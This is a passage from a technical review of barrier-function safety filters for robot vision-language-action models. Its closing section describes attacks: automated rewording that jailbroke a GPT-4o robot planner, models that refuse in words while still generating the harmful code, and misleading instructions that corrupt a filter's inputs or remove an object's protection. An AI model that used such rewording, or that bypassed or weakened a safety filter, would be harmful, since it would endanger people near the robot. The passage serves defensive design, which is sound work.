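A team could also accept small violations. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the robot stays in a slightly enlarged set if the error from holding commands is small enough. An engineer can enlarge the obstacle by the same amount in advance.

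### Delayed commands and old measurements

A delay is more dangerous than a hold of the same length. Suppose the filter runs every 0.05 seconds with α = 10, but the arm executes each command one step late. The fingertip starts at rest 5 cm from the hazard, and the model keeps proposing full speed towards it. The clearance at successive updates is 50, 50, 25, 0 and −12.5 mm. The fingertip enters the hazard because each command was correct for the position the filter measured, but the arm was still executing these commands after the fingertip had moved closer.

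With one step of delay, αT can be at most ¼, so α can be at most 5 here. A better solution is to predict where the arm will be when the command takes effect and apply the barrier condition there. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines its safe set with a backup controller that updates only at fixed intervals, so the set accounts for the input being held constant between updates.

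The hazard's own motion needs another term. If it approaches at speed w, the filter should require

ḣ_robot − w ≥ −αh

where ḣ_robot is the change in clearance caused by the robot alone. Without w, a model that keeps pushing towards the hazard can bring h down to −w/α. With α = 10, that is 5 mm inside the hazard at 50 mm/s, but 16 cm inside at 1.6 m/s. VLPSA includes this term. Agarwal's filter does not, and Agarwal states that it gives no continuous-time guarantee around moving hazards. Each step enforces the condition only for the latest estimated position.

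That estimate can also jump. If a correction moves the ellipsoid 48 mm towards the arm, a clearance of 30 mm becomes −18 mm and the robot is outside the safe set (assumption 3). The barrier condition then requires the arm to retreat at 0.18 m/s, slowing as the clearance recovers. If the arm can't retreat that fast, the proof no longer applies.

A filter can prepare for such jumps by letting its margin grow with the age of the data. If the measurement error is at most e and the hazard moves no faster than w, the hazard lies within

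e + w × age

of its last measured position. The age has to count from the moment the camera took the picture, because processing takes time too. With an error of 20 mm and a speed of 50 mm/s, the margin is 32.5 mm after 0.25 seconds and 120 mm after two seconds. This would help when tracking fails. Agarwal's tracker then keeps the last accepted position while it searches for the hazard, which amounts to assuming that the hazard has stopped.

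Hazard labels also go out of date. Agarwal's vision-language model takes about 1.15 seconds to name a hazard, and in that time a hand could appear where the model saw a box. If people need more clearance than boxes, the filter can start with the box's margin and widen it towards the person's until a new label arrives. Always using the person's margin would be simpler, but it might never let the arm pass a box in a narrow workspace.

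A fast filter can still act on old data, as VLPSA's physical system shows. The filter runs at 150 updates per second, but h changes 40 times per second and the laser scanners deliver at most 20 scans per second, so a person moving at 1.6 m/s travels at least 8 cm between scans. In one continuous trial, the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. h stayed positive throughout, although, as with AEGIS, it was computed from the filter's own map.

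### When no permitted command exists

A valid barrier function guarantees that the optimization program has a solution everywhere in the safe set, as long as the program leaves out the motors' limits. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) points out that this guarantee no longer holds once those limits are included.

Suppose a hand approaches the arm at 1.6 m/s and the arm can retreat at no more than 1.0 m/s. With α = 10 and a clearance of h metres, the condition requires the arm to retreat at 1.6 − 10h m/s or faster. When the clearance falls below 6 cm, the arm can't retreat fast enough to meet the condition. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this limit for VLPSA. Constraints can also conflict, for example when the only way to move the forearm away from one glass swings the gripper into another.

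Agarwal's published optimization program has five constraints on six components of motion and no speed limits. If the five constraints are linearly independent, some command always satisfies them all, so the solver returns a solution even when the arm can't move fast enough to follow it. A team should therefore log commands that saturate the arm's speed limits as well as infeasible programs.

For one constraint a·u ≥ b, with each component of u between −Uᵢ and Uᵢ, the test is simple. A permitted command exists exactly when

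Σᵢ |aᵢ| Uᵢ ≥ b

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses this kind of structure to check feasibility directly and find the closest command in a finite number of steps. It handles only one safety constraint, so a filter for five ellipsoids needs a more general test.

Several methods try to keep the permitted set from becoming empty. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (2021) chooses a new α in each state. In the example with the hand, the arm loses 0.6 m/s of clearance even at full retreat, so α must be at least 0.6/h. That is 15 per second at 4 cm and 30 at 2 cm. With a hold of 0.05 seconds, however, αT ≤ 1 limits α to 20 per second. Raising α therefore moves the point of failure from 6 cm to 3 cm but can't remove it.

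*Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) adds a constraint that keeps the robot away from states where the barrier condition and the control limits conflict. The new constraint can cause other conflicts, which may take further constraints to resolve. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) instead uses a smaller safe set of states from which a backup manoeuvre works within the control limits. This approach seems more dependable for an arm because an engineer can test the manoeuvre on the hardware, but it still requires a bound on the hazard's speed.

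### What the arm should do instead

When the program is infeasible, Agarwal executes the VLA's original action. This is the hardest response to defend, because infeasibility tends to occur close to a hazard, where an unchecked action does the most damage. Agarwal reports that the filter corrects about a quarter of all control steps but doesn't report how many steps are infeasible, so a reader can't tell how many collisions happened while the filter was effectively off.

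Braking is the simplest alternative. It is safe around stationary objects as long as the arm still has room to stop. A stopped arm can't avoid a hazard that is moving towards it, but stopping at least reduces the energy of the collision. The system should log the brake command like every other command, and the engineer should check that braking doesn't make the arm drop what it is holding.

A stored safe plan can do more than stop the arm. It can, for example, move the arm back the way it came. The predictive filters and PACS described earlier always keep such a plan ready. But the plan may no longer be safe if the hazard has moved, so the check has to cover everywhere the hazard could go before the plan ends, as PACS does for people.

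The filter can also relax the constraint and record by how much:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖² + p s², subject to ḣ ≥ −αh − s and s ≥ 0

The slack s measures the violation, and a large weight p keeps it small. According to *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025), most methods that combine a goal condition with a barrier condition add slack to the goal condition or to both. VLPSA relaxes only the goal condition, so its safety constraints can still conflict.

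The recorded slack bounds how far the robot can leave the safe set. If the robot starts in the safe set and s never exceeds S, then h never falls below −S/α. With α = 10, a slack of up to 0.1 m/s lets h fall at most 1 cm below zero. However, the relaxed program uses a little slack even when the strict program has a solution. For the fingertip with a shortfall of 0.20 m/s and p = 100, s is about 2 mm/s. The filter should therefore try the strict program first and relax it only if that fails.

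For most arms, it makes sense to try the strict program first, then the relaxed one with a limit on s, and then the stored plan or a brake. The original action should not be a fallback.

### Periods when the filter is off

Some systems turn the filter off on purpose, because an arm has to touch things to move them. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier to help a VLA recover from failed grasps. A small network reads object positions from the VLA's internal activations, and rules detect when the gripper has closed on nothing or dropped its object. After the first failure, the system pushes the gripper back and lets the VLA try again. If the VLA fails again in the same place, the system puts a spherical keep-out zone there so the VLA can't repeat the mistake.

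The filter enforces these zones only before the grasp. Zhang and colleagues switch it off while the arm grasps and transports an object, so that it doesn't interfere with contact. On LIBERO-plus, a simulated benchmark that varies conditions such as camera angle and lighting, the method raised the average task success of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT from 69.6% to 74.1%.

This is reasonable for recovering grasps, since the zones mark places where the VLA failed and may contain no obstacles. But these results measure task success rather than collisions. The same schedule would be a poor choice for a collision filter because, during transport, the gripper carries an object that can hit things, and VLPSA's results show how much protection depends on guarding it.

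VLPSA keeps its filter on throughout, but it clears from its map the detected boxes around the object to pick up and the place to put it, so the gripper can reach them. Anything else inside those boxes may disappear from the map too, such as a glass right behind a banana the robot is picking up. The system also discards sensor readings very close to the arm, because they usually come from the arm itself. Wilkinson and colleagues note that this loses no information as long as no obstacle starts inside that zone. An object already touching the arm violates this condition, so the filter may not register it.

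An exception should therefore be as narrow as the task allows. An exception for grasping a cup should let the fingers touch the cup but not the glass beside it, and shouldn't let the forearm touch either. When the exception ends, the system should recalculate h before relying on the proof, because the arm may be outside the safe set. The motor log should mark every command sent under an exception, after an infeasible program or with the filter inactive. Otherwise, a collision during an exception looks the same in the log as a filter failure.

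## Keeping the task on course after the filter intervenes

A robot can avoid touching the glass and still fail to fetch the dish. The filter may hold the arm in front of an obstacle until time runs out, or push it into a position where the model's next actions are useless. In both cases the safety function h stays positive, so the safety log shows no violations.

### Stalling at the boundary

The fingertip in the earlier example got stuck in front of the sphere because its target was on the far side. The one-constraint formula shows where this can happen. When the filter intervenes on a velocity command near a stationary obstacle, it returns

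u = u_model + r a/‖a‖², with r = −αh − a·u_model

The robot stands still when u = 0, which requires the proposal to equal −r a/‖a‖² and so point straight at the obstacle. Substituting this into the definition of r gives r = −αh + r, so h = 0. If the model keeps proposing to move, the filter can therefore bring the robot to rest only at the edge of the safe set, and only where the proposal is head-on. Changing α affects how quickly the robot gets there but not where it stops.

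Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2021) showed that quadratic programs with a goal condition and a barrier condition can create unwanted resting points. Some of these points are stable, so a robot that starts near one ends up there.

Whether the fingertip can escape depends on the obstacle's shape. Suppose the model always points at a target that lies a distance L behind the obstacle's near surface, and that surface has a radius of curvature ρ. If the fingertip is a small distance y to one side of the resting point, the part of the proposal that runs along the surface is proportional to

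y(L/ρ − 1)

If L is larger than ρ, this motion carries the fingertip farther to the side and eventually around the obstacle. For the 10 cm sphere, with a target 30 cm behind the near surface and a proposed speed of 0.30 m/s, any sideways offset doubles about every 0.35 seconds, so the stall is temporary.

If L is smaller than ρ, the same motion brings the fingertip back to the resting point. For example, the smallest ellipsoid around a cereal box 6 cm deep, 19 cm wide and 30 cm high has a front radius of curvature of 52 cm horizontally and 130 cm vertically. If the target is less than 52 cm behind that surface, the resting point attracts the fingertip from every side, and a small random push won't free it. The model has to generate a different route, or something else has to replace the plan.

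### When corrections lead away from the training data

A VLA learns by imitating demonstrations, so its actions are most reliable in similar situations. When the filter corrects an action, the arm moves to a position where the cameras show an unfamiliar view, and the VLA's next proposal may be worse. Its proposals can stay worse long after the filter has stopped intervening. English and colleagues suggest that the effect accumulates on long tasks, where the arm passes the same obstacles repeatedly, which would explain AEGIS's lower success on those tasks.

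Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, keep the filter and change the demonstrations. Their method, InteR-VLA, collects them in one of two ways:

- **Diverse** demonstrations complete the task along curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way.
- **Multimodal** demonstrations place an obstacle on the direct path, and the operator steers over it or round either side.

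The first kind requires no knowledge of future hazards. The second covers the filter's likely corrections more directly, but the team has to know what sort of obstacle to expect.

Huang and colleagues tested both on a physical arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. For each task, they recorded 50 direct demonstrations and then 150 more of one kind, so every policy had the same amount of data. They fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and used a filter like AEGIS. An obstacle blocked the shortest path in every test run. The table gives safe-success rates over 20 runs each.

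| Extra demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct | On | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Diverse | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Multimodal | On | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in success rate from 0% for the unfiltered policy, which collided in every run, to as much as 90%. The filter alone raised the rate to 5% or 40%, and the new demonstrations account for the rest. The best result was 18 successes in 20 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 68% and 99%.

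The benefit carried over to larger obstacles, unfamiliar obstacle types and new locations, where policies trained on either kind of data scored at least 20 percentage points higher than those trained on direct demonstrations. With two obstacles at once or an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped one, they reached at least 55%, while policies trained on direct demonstrations reached 0% and 5%, respectively. The variety of paths mattered more than the number of demonstrations. On the sponge task, π0.5 with only 50 extra demonstrations reached 60% with multimodal data and 50% with diverse data. Training on multimodal data for the sponge task and direct data for the drawer task gave 65% on the drawer task.

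Huang and colleagues attribute these results to data coverage. The filter pushes the arm into states the policy hasn't seen, they argue, and broader training data makes those states familiar. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from stalling. When an obstacle blocks the direct path, a policy trained only on direct paths will tend to propose moving straight at it, which is the condition for a stall.

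Another explanation for the gain is that the filter probably had less to correct, because the new policies often avoided the obstacle without it. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off on the sponge task, the π0.5 policy with diverse data still avoided the obstacle in 80% of runs and the one with multimodal data in 65%, while the policy with direct data never did. They don't report how often the filter intervened, which would show how much of the gain came from recovery and how much from better proposals. The filter was still necessary, because with unfamiliar obstacles the two new policies were safe without it in only 50% and 35% of runs.

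### What the coverage proposition proves

Huang and colleagues support the method with a proposition about how often the robot visits each state. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in the new ones, and p_S the distribution that the robot visits when the filter is on. TV is the total variation distance between two distributions. If a share β of the data is new, the training distribution becomes

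p′ = (1 − β)p₀ + βp_ν

The proposition states that if TV(p_ν, p_S) < TV(p₀, p_S), then TV(p′, p_S) < TV(p₀, p_S) too. The proof is one application of the triangle inequality:

TV(p′, p_S) ≤ (1 − β)TV(p₀, p_S) + β TV(p_ν, p_S)

The proof is correct, but it holds p_S fixed. The states a filtered robot visits depend on the actions its policy proposes, and retraining on the new data changes the policy. After retraining, the relevant distance is therefore from p′ to a new distribution, p_S′.

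The conclusion can fail. Suppose all the demonstrations follow one direct route, but the filter pushes the arm into a region on the left for half the time. The distance is 50%. The team adds demonstrations in that region until they make up half the data, so p′ matches the old p_S. But the retrained policy now heads left by itself and meets a second obstacle there, and the filter pushes the arm farther left. If the arm now spends 20% of its time on the direct route, 20% in the first region and 60% in the new one, the distance rises to 60%.

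The triangle inequality also gives a condition under which this can't happen. The new distance is smaller than the original one if

TV(p_S, p_S′) < β(TV(p₀, p_S) − TV(p_ν, p_S))

In the experiments, β was 0.75. If the new demonstrations had a distance of 0.4 from p_S and the direct ones had 0.8, the guarantee would hold as long as retraining shifted the visited states by no more than 0.3. A team can estimate this shift only by running both policies with the filter on, which Huang and colleagues deliberately avoid to limit the effort of collecting data. The proposition is therefore a reason to try the method, and the evidence that it works comes from the robot tests.

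### Slowing down without leaving the path

A filter can also avoid unfamiliar positions by changing only the timing of the motion. PACS, the filter by Römer and colleagues that stores a verified stop, brakes along the path in the model's action chunk. The arm therefore stays at positions on that path, though it may reach them late. This is probably one reason PACS did not reduce average task success in their tests.

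The model's input may still be unfamiliar, since the demonstrations probably contain few moments when the arm stops mid-movement. But its next action is more likely to be sensible from a familiar position than from one it wasn't trained on.

The robot has to change its path when an obstacle won't move. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an obstacle blocked the direct route in every run, so braking on that route would have kept the arm safe but left the task unfinished. The robot also has to change its path when waiting there is unsafe, for example because a person is moving towards the stopped arm.

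For most arms, it makes sense to brake first and wait for a fixed time. If the obstacle is still there, the system can sample several new action chunks from the model and look for one that passes the check. The filter should push the arm off the path only if none passes, because this step is the most likely to take the arm outside the training data. The waiting time should depend on the hazard. A few seconds is reasonable when a person is reaching across the table, but waiting for a cereal box to move is pointless.

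### Masking actions before the model chooses

A filter normally receives only the finished action. A team with access to the model's internals can apply the constraint earlier, so that the model itself chooses among the permitted actions.

*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeDec, a method for models that choose from a short list of actions, such as moving ahead or turning. Such a model gives each action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. SafeDec predicts the next position for each action and checks it against a rule written in signal temporal logic. The hard version sets the score of every violating action to minus infinity, which gives it zero probability. If the model gives 60% to moving ahead, 30% to turning left and 10% to turning right, and moving ahead would break the rule, the probabilities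 become 75% for left and 25% for right.

The soft version keeps all actions available but favours those that satisfy the rule by a wide margin. It adds β exp(αr) to each action's score, where r is positive if the action satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. With α = 1 and β = 10, an action with r = 0.1 gets about 2 points more than one with r = −0.1, which multiplies its odds relative to that action by about seven. The robot may still take the violating action if the model scored it much higher before this addition.

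Kapoor and colleagues tested three navigation models in simulated homes, with rules that kept the robot out of certain regions or inside certain rooms. The figures below are averages over the three models and both rules, with 200 episodes for each combination.

| Method | Rule satisfied | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 73.9% | 81.8% |
| Filter that turns on the spot | 100% | 72.0% |
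| Hard masking | 100% | 74.8% |
| Soft weighting | 87.4% | 78.5% |

Hard masking was less than three points better than a crude filter. Soft weighting preserved more task success but let the robot break the rule in about one episode in eight, so it shouldn't replace a filter where a violation can hurt someone.

Step-by-step masking also changes the model's behaviour more than it seems to. Suppose the model is equally likely to enter the left or the right corridor and both entrances are permitted, but 90% of its routes through the left corridor later break the rule, while none through the right do. Sampling whole routes and keeping only those that satisfy the rule would send the robot left about 9% of the time. Masking still sends it left half the time, because it checks only the next step, and then has to block most of what the model proposes there.

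In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) use a filter that checks beyond the robot's next position. Rules with deadlines, such as reaching a charger within 60 steps, require this because the next position alone doesn't show whether the robot still has time. They first build another policy solely to satisfy the rule. At each step, the filter simulates each possible action followed by this policy, and permits the action only if the rule can still be satisfied.

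The filter chooses the probability distribution over permitted actions that is closest to the foundation model's own, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As in masking, this amounts to removing the other actions and rescaling the remaining probabilities. The guarantee is similar to a fallback controller's. A permitted action always exists if the second policy can satisfy the rule from the start and the motion model is exact. If an error in the motion model leaves no permitted action, the second policy takes over, but the guarantee is lost.

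In 200 simulated runs per setting, the robot had to find a laptop while following a rule that required it to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. With the filter, it satisfied the rule every time, while the unmodified models never did. The filter's effect on success at finding the laptop varied widely between models. SPOC, which was trained only by imitation, fell from 81.5% to 71.5% with one version of the second policy and to 59.0% with another. FLaRe, which had further training by reinforcement learning, fell from 100% to 99.0% and 95.5%. Models whose training included recovering from their own mistakes seem to handle such detours better, although three models are too few to be sure. The rule expires after 180 steps, but a run can last 500, so a permanent keep-out zone would need a separate rule.

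### Correcting a motion while the model generates it

Models such as π0.5 output continuous motions, so there is no list of actions to mask. They start from random numbers and turn them into an action chunk in about ten steps, a process called flow matching. English and colleagues insert a correction after each of these steps. Their method predicts the gripper's position after each of the ten actions in the unfinished chunk and requires

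B_j ≥ (1 − γ)B_{j−1}

where B_j is the clearance after action j, minus a margin of 1 cm. They use γ = 0.9, so the clearance may shrink by at most 90% per action. If the chunk breaks this condition, a solver finds the smallest change that repairs it, and the model continues from the corrected version. The arm can therefore begin to turn several actions before it reaches the obstacle, and the model can adjust the rest of the motion to match.

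On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues' method had a task success rate of 81.6%, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS when the arm could only translate. On long tasks, the rates were 76.8% and 43.8%. Their method had an advantage in these comparisons because it took obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. They also didn't test a version that looks ten actions ahead but corrects only the finished chunk, so it isn't clear whether the gain comes from looking ahead or from letting the model respond to the corrections.

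The method can still take the arm into unfamiliar positions. On one task, picking up a bowl between a small dish and a plate, success was 70% at the harder level, against 88% for AEGIS. English and colleagues explain that the obstacle forced the joints to bend far beyond their usual range. The constraint can't prevent this because it covers only the gripper's position.

An anonymous project page, *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, describes a similar method that also limits joint speeds and penalises jerky motion. It combines all the barriers into one smooth function. In more than 150 trials on a small physical arm, the method had a safety rate of 100% and a task success rate of 77%, compared with 68% and 68% for an ordinary barrier filter, and 15% and 75% for the unfiltered π0. The page claims forward invariance "in the denoising time", meaning that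 once the chunk of commands satisfies the constraint while the model is refining it, further refinement can't undo this. This doesn't establish that the arm will stay in its safe set when it executes the commands.

The methods differ in what they need from the model and in how strictly their output meets the constraint:

| Method | Access needed | Does the final output meet the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
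| Hard masking (Kapoor and colleagues) | Scores of all actions, approximate motion model | Yes, for the predicted next position |
| Soft weighting (Kapoor and colleagues) | The same | Not always |
| Distribution shaping (Yüksel and Aksaray) | Probabilities over a finite set of actions, exact motion model, second policy | Yes, up to the rule's deadline |
| Constrained flow matching (English and colleagues) | Every generation step | Yes, if the solver succeeds, for the gripper and simplified obstacles |
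| Barrier-enhanced flow matching | Every generation step | The page claims this for the chunk |

English and colleagues' procedure also corrects the chunk after the last generation step. Without that correction, the last step could break the constraint again. The procedure has no fallback if the solver fails.

None of these methods suits a VLA whose interface returns only finished chunks. Even with full access, an ordinary filter should check each command just before the arm executes it, because the obstacle or the arm may have moved since the model generated the chunk. If the earlier constraint works well, this filter will rarely have to intervene.

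### Training with the filter in place

A policy that trains with the filter on can learn what its actions do after the filter corrects them. In principle this need not reduce performance, because a filter that changes only unsafe actions leaves every safe strategy available, and training can still find the best one. But a VLA with fixed weights can't learn that strategy. The recent evidence comes from small networks trained by reinforcement learning for one task, not from foundation models.

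Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to cross the other's line without falling, colliding or leaving the field. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tries to cause failures, then trained the playing policy with this filter on. In simulation, the policy won 76.5% of its games and was safe in 90.0%. It wasn't safe in every game because the filter is a learned approximation.

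To test whether the filter alone was responsible, Wu and colleagues added it to four kinds of policy that had trained without it. Their safe rates rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far below 76.5%. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut the best of these policies' win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues observed that such policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter has to override them repeatedly. A pretrained VLA with a new filter is in the same position, because it also trained without the filter.

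Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, go a step further and let the training signal pass through the filter. For a single active constraint, a small change in the proposal changes the executed command by

du = (I − a aᵀ/‖a‖²) du_model

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket removes the component towards the obstacle. If the fingertip is already at its speed limit, proposing to approach faster changes nothing, but proposing to move sideways does. With this formula, training concentrates on the sideways motion, which is what gets the robot round the obstacle.

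A common shortcut in training is to assume that the filter passes every change through unaltered. In simulated navigation among unfamiliar obstacles, Cinun and Hu found that this shortcut cut success from 61.4% to 6.2% with the same filter. On the training maps, the policy trained with the exact formula instead of the shortcut succeeded in 99.7% of runs with the filter on and 95.1% with it off.

A low intervention rate is a poor training target in itself. Adding a penalty for every correction, which might be expected to teach the policy to stay clear of the filter, reduced success on the hardest unfamiliar map from 76.2% to 61.4%. Failures, which include collisions and falls, rose from 20.6% to 38.6%, while timeouts fell from 3.2% to zero. On the easiest unfamiliar map, the penalty helped slightly.

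Training a VLA this way would take a lot of computation. SAFTER needed about 4 million steps to reach 90% success in training, which is 113 hours of motion at ten steps per second. That is easy to simulate in parallel with a small network, but much harder with a model that takes a large part of a second to produce each chunk. Broader demonstrations are more practical for most teams, at least until someone shows that a VLA can learn from a filter with far less data.

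### Telling the failures apart in the logs

A log that records the proposed command, the executed command and h at every step is enough to separate most cases. Two numbers help. The first is the executed speed divided by the proposed speed. The second shows how directly the proposal points at the obstacle:

c = −a·u_model / (‖a‖ ‖u_model‖)

The value c is 1 for head-on motion, 0 for motion along the surface and negative for a retreat. After the fingertip has approached the sphere head-on for one second, h is 7 mm, c is 1 and the executed speed is less than 5% of the proposed speed. If these values persist for several seconds, the robot has stalled.

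| Clearance h | Proposed command | Executed command | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero, steady | Fast, c near 1 | Almost no motion | Stall at the boundary |
| Comfortable | Normal speed, but no progress | Same as proposed | Unfamiliar state after an earlier correction |
| Comfortable | Almost no motion | Same as proposed | The model is idle |
| Low, changing | Unsafe again and again | Moves, but differs from the proposal | Policy not adapted to the filter |

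When several constraints are active, c for a single obstacle can be misleading, because two obstacles together can stop a robot that isn't heading straight at either. The stall is still visible in the speed ratio.

An idle model is easy to mistake for a stalled one because the arm stands still in both cases, but a stalled model keeps proposing movement while an idle one proposes almost none. English and colleagues found that the policy sometimes output neutral actions when its camera images carried little information, and that this idling caused most of their method's delays.

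An unfamiliar state is the hardest cause of failure to identify, because the filter's last correction may come some time before the task fails. The engineer can calculate the distance from the current arm position to the nearest position in the demonstrations. If this distance jumps at the first correction and stays high, the correction is the likely cause. If runs without any corrections fail in the same way, the model was probably already unreliable.

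When it is unclear whether the obstacle or the arm's position caused a failure, a short experiment can settle the question. The engineer puts the arm back in the position where it failed, removes the obstacle and lets the model continue. If the arm now completes the task, the obstacle was blocking it. If it fails from there but succeeds from the usual starting position, the position is the problem. Removing the obstacle also changes the camera images, so the test is worth repeating with the obstacle in view but out of the way.

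The share of steps with a correction can't replace this analysis because, like the performance bound discussed earlier, it weights a harmless correction the same as one that ruins the task. Timeouts and collisions also need separate counts, as in Cinun and Hu's results, because a change that turns collisions into timeouts makes the robot safer without changing the success rate.

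## Rules about meaning, and deliberate attacks

A filter's safety claim holds for every sequence of proposed actions, including one chosen to cause harm. If the filter keeps the gripper clear of the glass whatever the VLA proposes, no instruction can make the gripper hit the glass. This is true only if the filter's inputs and code are sound, and in some designs a misleading instruction also affects those inputs. A distance constraint also doesn't prevent harms other than collisions, such as spilling water on a laptop (assumption 7).

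### What a filter protects against

Training a language model to refuse harmful requests gives much weaker protection. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner built on GPT-4o with requests such as to drive at a person or block an emergency exit. The planner refused 98.75% of direct requests, but when an automated search reworded them, 92.3% of the attempts succeeded.

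Screening the model's text isn't enough either. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, point out that "move forward" is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff. They also describe models that refuse an instruction in words but still generate the code that carries it out. A filter that checks the command sent to the robot against the robot's measured state avoids both problems.

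If a certified controller's guarantee covers the worst case, even an attacker who knows every constraint can't find a proposed action that makes the robot violate one. A conformal margin is not enough, because it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and an attacker has an incentive to make them differ. For the same reason, a collision rate measured with ordinary instructions is a poor estimate of the rate under attack. If the constraints conflict or the motors saturate in some rare state, an attacker may be able to steer the robot there every time.

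An attacker can also stop the robot from finishing its task, or cause any harm that the constraints don't cover. Anyone who can send commands directly to the motors or change the filter's settings can bypass the filter (assumption 6). The filter should therefore run as a separate program that the foundation model has no permission to change, preferably on a separate computer.

### When the filter and the model share an input

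AEGIS, the filter by Hu and colleagues, keeps the robot from hitting the obstacle that a vision-language model identifies from the user's instruction and an image of the scene. The VLA acts on the same instruction and scene, so a misleading instruction could affect both models. For example, it could send the VLA towards a glass and also cause the vision-language model to identify a vase as the main hazard. AEGIS would then protect the vase but not the glass.

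KNOWS is more exposed to attack because it exempts from protection the object that the VLA's attention singles out. An attacker who gets the VLA to reach for the glass will probably shift its attention there too. That would remove the glass's protection without the attacker having to deceive a second model.

Ordinary errors can coincide in the same way. If the VLA steers the robot toward the glass in 5% of runs and the filter fails to detect the glass in 5%, independent errors coincide in 0.25% of runs. If both errors come from the same misread image, they can coincide in up to 5% of runs, 20 times as often. An attacker would look for inputs that cause both errors.

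To restore independence, a team has to trace each of the filter's inputs back to its source:

| What the filter needs to know | Source shared with the model | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Where the obstacles are | The VLA's camera | A laser scanner or depth sensor that the VLA doesn't use |
| Which objects are hazards | The user's instruction | All measured surfaces, plus fixed keep-out zones |
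| What the gripper may touch | The VLA's attention | A list that the operator has approved |
| Which rules apply | The conversation with the user | A file that only the robot's owner can change |

Fixed keep-out zones are the most robust of these, because the filter can check them from the joint angles, without a camera or a language model. They work only for hazards that stay in place. Separate sensors help less if they share a weakness. For example, two depth cameras may both fail to detect clear glass.

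A useful rule for everything else is that untrusted text may add constraints but never remove them. A misleading sentence can then make the robot stop unnecessarily, but it can't remove the constraints that protect the glass. The one exception is permission to touch an object while grasping it, which should come from the operator's list.

### Turning "no water above the laptop" into a constraint

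Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety. Action safety, the only kind most filters cover, concerns physical limits such as collisions and joint ranges. Decision safety concerns whether an action makes sense in context, so a robot that puts a soft toy on a hot stove violates it even if the robot hits nothing on the way. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable and can trust it appropriately.

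Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, extend a barrier filter to some rules of the second kind. Their system builds a labelled 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 depth images. For each object on the map, it asks GPT-4o three things about the item in the gripper:

- Which positions relative to the object are unsafe? The system has 12 to choose from, such as above, under and around.
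- Should the robot move more cautiously near the object?
- May the robot rotate the item it is holding?

If the robot holds a cup of water, GPT-4o should answer that "above the laptop" is unsafe. The system then copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth closed surface around both sets. This produces a column over the laptop, described by a function g that equals 1 on the surface and is smaller inside. The barrier function is

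h(x) = g(x) − 1

where x is the gripper's position. From here on, the filter treats the column like any other obstacle. If the robot holds a dry sponge instead, the column disappears and only the laptop itself remains.

To make the robot more cautious, the filter changes α. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues replaced α(h) = h² with α(h) = ¼h², so h could fall only a quarter as fast at any given distance from the boundary.

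The rule against tilting the cup is weaker, because Brunke and colleagues add it to the objective as a penalty rather than as a constraint. They do this to make infeasibility less likely. In a simplified version with one axis of rotation, the filter chooses the rotation speed ω that minimises

(ω − ω_model)² + w(θ + ωΔt)²

where θ is the current tilt, Δt is the time step and w is the weight of the penalty. If the model keeps proposing the same rotation, the cup comes to rest at a tilt of

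θ = ω_model/(wΔt)

A penalty weight that holds the cup's tilt at 10 degrees against a proposal of 0.5 rad/s lets the tilt reach 20 degrees against a proposal of 1 rad/s. A penalty therefore doesn't protect against arbitrary proposals. A hard limit, for example with h = θ_max² − θ², would protect against them, but the team then needs a fallback for when this limit conflicts with another constraint.

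Brunke and colleagues tested eight combinations of scene and held object on a physical arm steered by a person. In five of the eight, a filter that checked only for collisions let the arm break a constraint in 31% to 65% of time steps on average. With the semantic filter, there were no violations. The semantic filter also worked with learned diffusion policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

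These results show that the filter enforces its list of constraints, but not that the list is complete. In a separate test against more than 50 reference constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of them when prompted about each pair of objects separately, but only 60% of the constraints it wrote were correct. When prompted for all the constraints at once, it found 78%, and only 29% of what it wrote was correct. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so the results may be worse in a new kitchen. Unnecessary constraints restrict the robot's movement, while a missing one leaves the laptop unprotected.

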